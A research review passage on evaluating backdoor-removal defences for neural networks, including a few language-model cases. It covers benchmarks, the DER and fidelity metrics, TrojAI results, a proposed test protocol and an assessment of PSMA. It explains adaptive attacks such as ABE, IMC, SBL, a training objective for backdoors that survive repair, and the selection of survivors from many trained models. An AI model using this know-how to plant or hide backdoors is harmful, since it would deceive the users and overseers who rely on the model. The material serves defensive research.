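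Even for linear functions of ordinary numbers, the random shift fails, because $x+r$ may lie outside the range of valid inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through $x$, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. They fit a straight line to the model's outputs at these points, use the line's value at $x$, and take the median over many repetitions.

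Errors grow when the defender extends the line to $x$. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ for inputs with $n$ values, the basic method needs a model accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an answer within 0.1 would require accuracy to within about 0.0000016. A refined version reduces the growth in error if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious. The accuracy requirement is much stricter for functions more complicated than straight lines.

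Another limit applies however good the algorithm is. If the true function has no structure, a defender can't infer its value at $x$ from its values at other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in this case a defender who can only query the suspect model does essentially no better than one who learns from labelled examples. They note that Christiano and colleagues proved something similar for defenders who can read the weights, under assumptions about cryptographic methods for hiding how a program works.

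Image recognition and language clearly have structure, since networks can learn them from limited data. Nobody has yet described that structure precisely enough for a proof of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

One could imitate the method by asking a language model many random rewordings of the same question and taking the most common answer, but this would not remove a trigger that is a topic. The rewordings would all keep the original meaning, so every version of the question would contain the topic.

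## How should a removal method be tested against an attacker who knows it?

No proof yet guarantees that a defender can remove a backdoor from an image or language model, so the evidence for any removal method comes from experiments. If an experiment includes only attacks older than the defence, a low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has read its paper and built a backdoor to beat it.

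### What defence papers test now

For each of the 183 papers in their review, Abad and colleagues recorded whether the researchers had tested an adaptive attacker. Researchers had done so in 55% of the 133 papers from AI conferences and 67% of the 48 from security conferences, which gives a weighted average of about 58%. These counts are a better guide than the review's introduction, which states that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers".

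The 58% includes any paper with an adaptive test, however weak the attack. A paper reporting one small variation on BadNets could count the same as one reporting months of attempts to break its own defence. So the introduction's claim that strong tests are rare may be right, but the review doesn't measure how rare they are.

Other gaps are easier to measure. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, while 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy their attacks were, about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs.

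### What happened when one group tested many defences

Abad and colleagues also tested 15 defences themselves against five standard attacks, using four network designs on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time. None of the attacks targeted a particular defence, so these experiments test whether defences work under new conditions, not whether they withstand an adaptive attacker.

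The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR, in percent, with 1% of the training images poisoned. NAD and I-BAU repair trained models, Trap and Replace changes the training process, and MetaSift selects clean images before training. The averages cover only completed runs, so the rows may not include the same networks.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
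| NAD | 64.5 / 33.2 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 40.2 / 24.6 | 2.1 / 0.9 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2 / 18.1 | 14.6 / 2.9 |
| MetaSift | 12.3 / 22.7 | 70.8 / 0.2 |

Without an attack or a defence, the networks' clean accuracy was 72% to 91% on CIFAR-100 and 58% to 82% on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU therefore stopped the backdoors on ImageNet-1K only by making the networks useless. MetaSift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, although it ruined the networks on CIFAR-100.

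NAD's 50% ASR probably comes from ruined networks rather than a backdoor. Its accuracy was 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes, and its average ASR was also 50% on networks trained without any poison. A ruined network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise, so averaging a few such networks could easily give 50%.

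Abad and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several of them. The collapse on ImageNet-1K therefore shows that the default settings don't transfer, but a defender who tuned them might do better.

Two of the attacks also failed on ImageNet-1K before any defence was applied. AdvDoor's ASR was below 0.1% and Narcissus's was below 2%, so a defence that had no effect could have appeared to stop them. Anyone testing a removal method has to report ASR both before and after the repair, but many papers report only the ASR after it.

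Results can also vary between runs of the same test. When Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied a lot for more than half of them.

### Benchmarks and competitions with fixed attacks

Pang, Zhang and colleagues criticised defence papers as early as 2020, in *TrojanZoo*, for assuming that attackers don't adapt to the defence. They built an open platform with 8 attacks and 14 defences so anyone could run new combinations or modify an attack.

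Two of the attacks can adapt to a defence. Adversarial Backdoor Embedding (ABE) trains a second network to distinguish triggered from clean inputs by the backdoored model's internal representations, and trains the backdoored model to make the two hard to tell apart. Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) adjusts the trigger and the model's weights together, instead of fixing the trigger first, which gives the attacker more ways to evade a defence. Pang and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could evade most of the defences when each was used alone.

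BackdoorBench, from 2022, made comparisons easier by running attacks and defences through the same code. According to Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, it also standardised the measurements, including a combined score called the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ACC})+1\big]$$

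where $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{ACC}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy. A common set of attacks makes scores comparable, but it also gives defence developers a fixed target to tune against.

The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2022 had the same limitation. IEEE Computer Society (2023) reports 1,706 valid submissions from 44 teams, six of which beat the best published methods. After the winning team's repair, the ASR was 0.12% and the models answered 98.14% of triggered inputs correctly, a measure the organisers call poisoned accuracy. This measure is useful because a repaired model can stop giving the attacker's answer and still give a wrong one.

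The entrants wrote removal methods for models that the organisers had already poisoned. Nothing in the IEEE Computer Society's account suggests that an attacker then studied the entries and trained new backdoors to survive them. The winning score is therefore good evidence of how well the method works on those models, but weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The organisers found that many methods worked only on certain datasets or network designs, even against fixed attacks.

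Later competitions have kept this format. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit* gives entrants three ready-made backdoored language models for each task. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition on finding triggers, and acknowledges that the competition used one attack scenario and didn't assess running time.

In one track of CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), entrants submitted backdoored networks, the organisers ran several detectors on them, and the networks that were hardest to detect won. A removal competition could similarly publish the removal methods first, then rank the submitted networks by their attack success rate after repair.

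### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised effort was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began with detection and added removal in a second phase. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the US standards agency NIST tested the removal methods. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, ran each team's method on them without revealing which were which, and measured the results on data the teams had never seen. This prevents a team from tuning its method on the test data, which is a risk when the same people build and test the defence.

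The main score was called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Fidelity penalises a ruined model much more than DER does. Suppose a ten-class model starts with 94% clean accuracy and 98% ASR. Scrambling its weights lowers both to about 10%, while a good repair leaves it with 92% accuracy and 2% ASR.

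| What the defender does | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| Scrambles the weights | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Makes a good repair | 0.97 | 0.96 |

By DER, scrambling the model is slightly better than leaving it alone.

Fidelity has a different weakness when some of the test models are clean. A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so the first factor is set to 1, and a method that leaves the model alone gets full marks. Clean and backdoored models therefore need separate scores. In TrojAI's language-model round, the leaderboard averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. The top entry scored 0.52, and its repaired models still had a mean ASR of 66%.

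Pang and colleagues pointed out that TrojAI's attacks were fixed, so nobody could use the programme to test an adaptive attacker. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that work on advanced ones was limited. They list adaptive triggers among the problems that still need research, and conclude that current removal methods can't guarantee a trojan is completely gone.

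### What makes an adaptive test sound

Abad and colleagues call for an adaptive attacker in every evaluation in their guidelines, citing older guides by Carlini and colleagues (2019) on adversarial examples and Arp and colleagues (2022) on machine learning in computer security. The attack also has to be well designed, because a badly designed one will fail against almost any defence.

A sound test begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker and the defender each know and control. It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the removal method and its usual settings but not which clean images the defender will use.

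The threat model also has to limit the defender. BackdoorBench's version of ANP, for example, chooses the pruning threshold by measuring ASR on the test set, which requires the real trigger. When *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) replaced this with a rule that didn't use the trigger, the loss of clean accuracy on networks without a working backdoor rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

The attack should target the assumption that the defence depends on, as the pruning-aware attack did with pruning and Grond did with CLP. One attack that puts the backdoor outside dormant neurons would reveal more about fine-pruning than ten more attacks that put it inside them.

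If the attacker controls training, a general version of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)+\mu\,L_{\text{trigger}}\big(R(\theta)\big)$$

where $R(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the defender's repair and $\mu$ sets how much the attacker cares about surviving it. The first two terms are ordinary poisoned training. The third is low only if the trigger still works after the repair.

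Running the full repair at every training step would usually take too long, and some repairs involve yes-or-no decisions that gradients can't pass through. Attackers therefore use an approximation, such as SBL's single round of simulated fine-tuning.

Getting the approximation right takes effort. With the wrong settings, SBL's simulated fine-tuning removed the backdoor it was meant to protect. A tester who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that adaptive attacks don't work.

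Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers who tune their own defence tune the competing defences just as carefully. Researchers should also tune the attack with the same care and report how many versions of it they tried. They should check that the attack works before the repair and against a deliberately weakened version of the defence. If it fails against the weakened version, its failure against the full one isn't evidence that the defence works.

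A supply-chain attacker can also train many models, run the known defence on each and publish the one whose backdoor survives best. Suppose a backdoor has a 5% chance of surviving, depending on the random starting weights. An attacker who trains 50 models has a chance of

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%$$

of getting at least one that survives. This works only if survival depends mainly on the model and not on the defender's choice of clean data. A mean ASR of 5% could therefore hide a serious weakness, and papers should report the worst run as well as the average.

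A small number of runs can't rule out such a weakness. If a method succeeds on all ten models in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 successes out of 30, the upper limit is about 10%.

### Measuring what the repair costs

Papers usually measure the harm done by removal as the drop in the backdoored model's clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues show that this drop can depend more on how the researchers trained the model than on the defence. In BackdoorBench, three of the sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware) use a schedule that should lower the learning rate after 100 epochs, but training ends at 100 epochs, so the rate never falls. These models are therefore less accurate than they should be before any defence is applied. Fine-tuning then completes their training, so the defence seems to improve clean accuracy.

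To separate these effects, they trained a twin of each backdoored model, with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. They then applied the same defences to the twins and swapped the two learning-rate schedules. The table averages the results for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Twin and schedule | Accuracy before defence (%) | Change after defence (points) |
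|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original schedule | 91.50 | +1.84 |
| WaNet, corrected schedule | 94.18 | −0.78 |
| BadNets, original schedule | 93.71 | −0.50 |
| BadNets, WaNet's schedule | 91.09 | +2.08 |

In all four cases, the defences bring the model to about 93.2% to 93.4% accuracy, so the apparent loss or gain mostly reflects where the model started. Of 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied mainly on the undertrained models to claim that removal doesn't reduce accuracy.

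The twins also show how much accuracy a user would lose by repairing a model that never had a backdoor. On BackdoorBench's BadNets tests, the loss ranged from 0.13 points for plain fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU. ABL, a defence that controls training, ruined most of its twins. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, and by 0.3 points with all of it.

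Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. Song and colleagues used a method called D3 to repair a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains elsewhere can cancel.

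The repairs also harmed classes other than the attacker's target, and different repairs harmed different classes. A user who relies on a road-sign classifier would want to know if the repair had made it worse at recognising stop signs. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the largest loss in any class and summarising the other large losses.

### A test protocol

Each row of this table pairs a suggested test for removal methods with a failure in an earlier experiment that shows why the test is needed.

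| Test | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of attack, at high and low poisoning rates | Neural Cleanse cut BadNets to an ASR of 2% but left WaNet at 99% |
| An adaptive attack | FT-SAM cut ordinary BadNets to 2.5%, but an SBL version stayed at 100% |
| Reactivation, with clean models for comparison | Retuning raised ASR from under 1% to 94% in models repaired with FST |
| Later fine-tuning and compression | Fine-tuning on clean data restored a pruned BadNets backdoor from 38% to 100% |
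| Clean accuracy, overall and by class | FT-SAM cut one ImageNet-10 model's accuracy from 90% to 37% |
| The same repair on clean models | I-BAU cost clean models 5.7 points |
| Imperfect clean data | A random sample from a poisoned training set contains poisoned images |
| Computing time and memory | Three defences in Abad and colleagues' tests didn't finish within ten hours |

The attacks should differ in ways that matter to the defence. A patch, an overlay, a slight warping of the image and a clean-label trigger make a better set than four patches of different sizes. Researchers must keep simple attacks in the set even when they add stronger ones. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, a defence based on clustering the training data left BadNets, the oldest attack, with an ASR of 94%.

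The reactivation test needs two control models that never had a backdoor, one left unmodified and one put through the same repair. If a few poisoned examples restore the backdoor in the cleansed model but don't plant one in either control, some of the original backdoor probably remained.

For altered triggers, the researchers should report the smallest change that works on each model.

After the repair, researchers should fine-tune the model on clean data at more than one learning rate, and continue for some time after the attack success rate (ASR) first reaches its lowest point. They should then quantise and prune copies of the model with common tools and measure ASR again on each copy. For a language model, they should measure the unwanted behaviour without the trigger and state how many attempts each prompt gets.

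The protocol is practical for small models. Testing four attacks on two datasets with five repeats requires 40 backdoored models, and five clean models per dataset make 50 in total. Abad and colleagues' completed runs took about an hour and a half each on average, so 50 similar runs would take about three days on one machine. Tuning the adaptive attack could easily take longer than everything else. Large language models need far more compute, so researchers may have to run the full protocol on a smaller model and repeat only the most informative tests on the large one.

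Researchers can save time by running the quickest tests first. If a method ruins clean models or fails against BadNets, it is inadequate, and they don't need to test it with an adaptive attack.

### Applying the protocol to one defence

PSMA, a method from the TrojAI programme, had some of the best removal scores in Reese and colleagues' report. It leaves the backdoor in the weights and compares the model's internal activity on each new input with its activity on up to 300 clean reference images. One version rejects suspicious inputs, and the other corrects the activity they produce so that the model can still answer.

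PSMA makes this comparison with a separate network that its developers trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with patch-triggered backdoors. The classifiers varied in design and had between 10 and 120 classes. The network ignores the order of the neurons and of the reference images, so it can work on models it was not trained on.

The table gives the results on TrojAI's image-classification removal round of June 2024, in percent except for fidelity.

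| Method | ASR, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.97 |

These are strong results, and those on clean models show that PSMA does little harm when there is no backdoor. But the report's account of PSMA omits much of what the protocol requires. PSMA's developers may have run further tests that the account doesn't mention.

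| Test | Does the account report it? |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of attack | Partly: many model designs, but only patch triggers in the training set |
| Adaptive attack | No |
| Reactivation with controls | No |
| Later fine-tuning and compression | No |
| Clean accuracy | Yes overall, but not by class |
| Clean models | Yes |
| Imperfect clean data | Yes |
| Computing cost | No |

Testing with imperfect data is a strength that few defence papers share. In a separate comparison, the correcting version left an ASR of 17.8% with suitable reference images, 29.0% with images from a different domain, and 25.7% when five of the 300 reference images were poisoned. Clean accuracy on backdoored models fell from 97% to 90% with the images from a different domain but didn't change with the poisoned ones.

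The most serious gap is the lack of an adaptive test, because PSMA depends on triggered inputs causing unusual activity. ABE, an attack in TrojanZoo, targets that assumption by training a model to produce similar internal activity for triggered and clean inputs. A fair test would adapt ABE to PSMA's comparison network, tune it over many attempts and report the highest ASR achieved.

Later changes to the model matter more for PSMA than for most repairs. PSMA leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who copies the model without PSMA gets a fully working backdoor. Fine-tuning or quantising the model would also change its internal activity, and PSMA might then miss triggered inputs that it used to catch.
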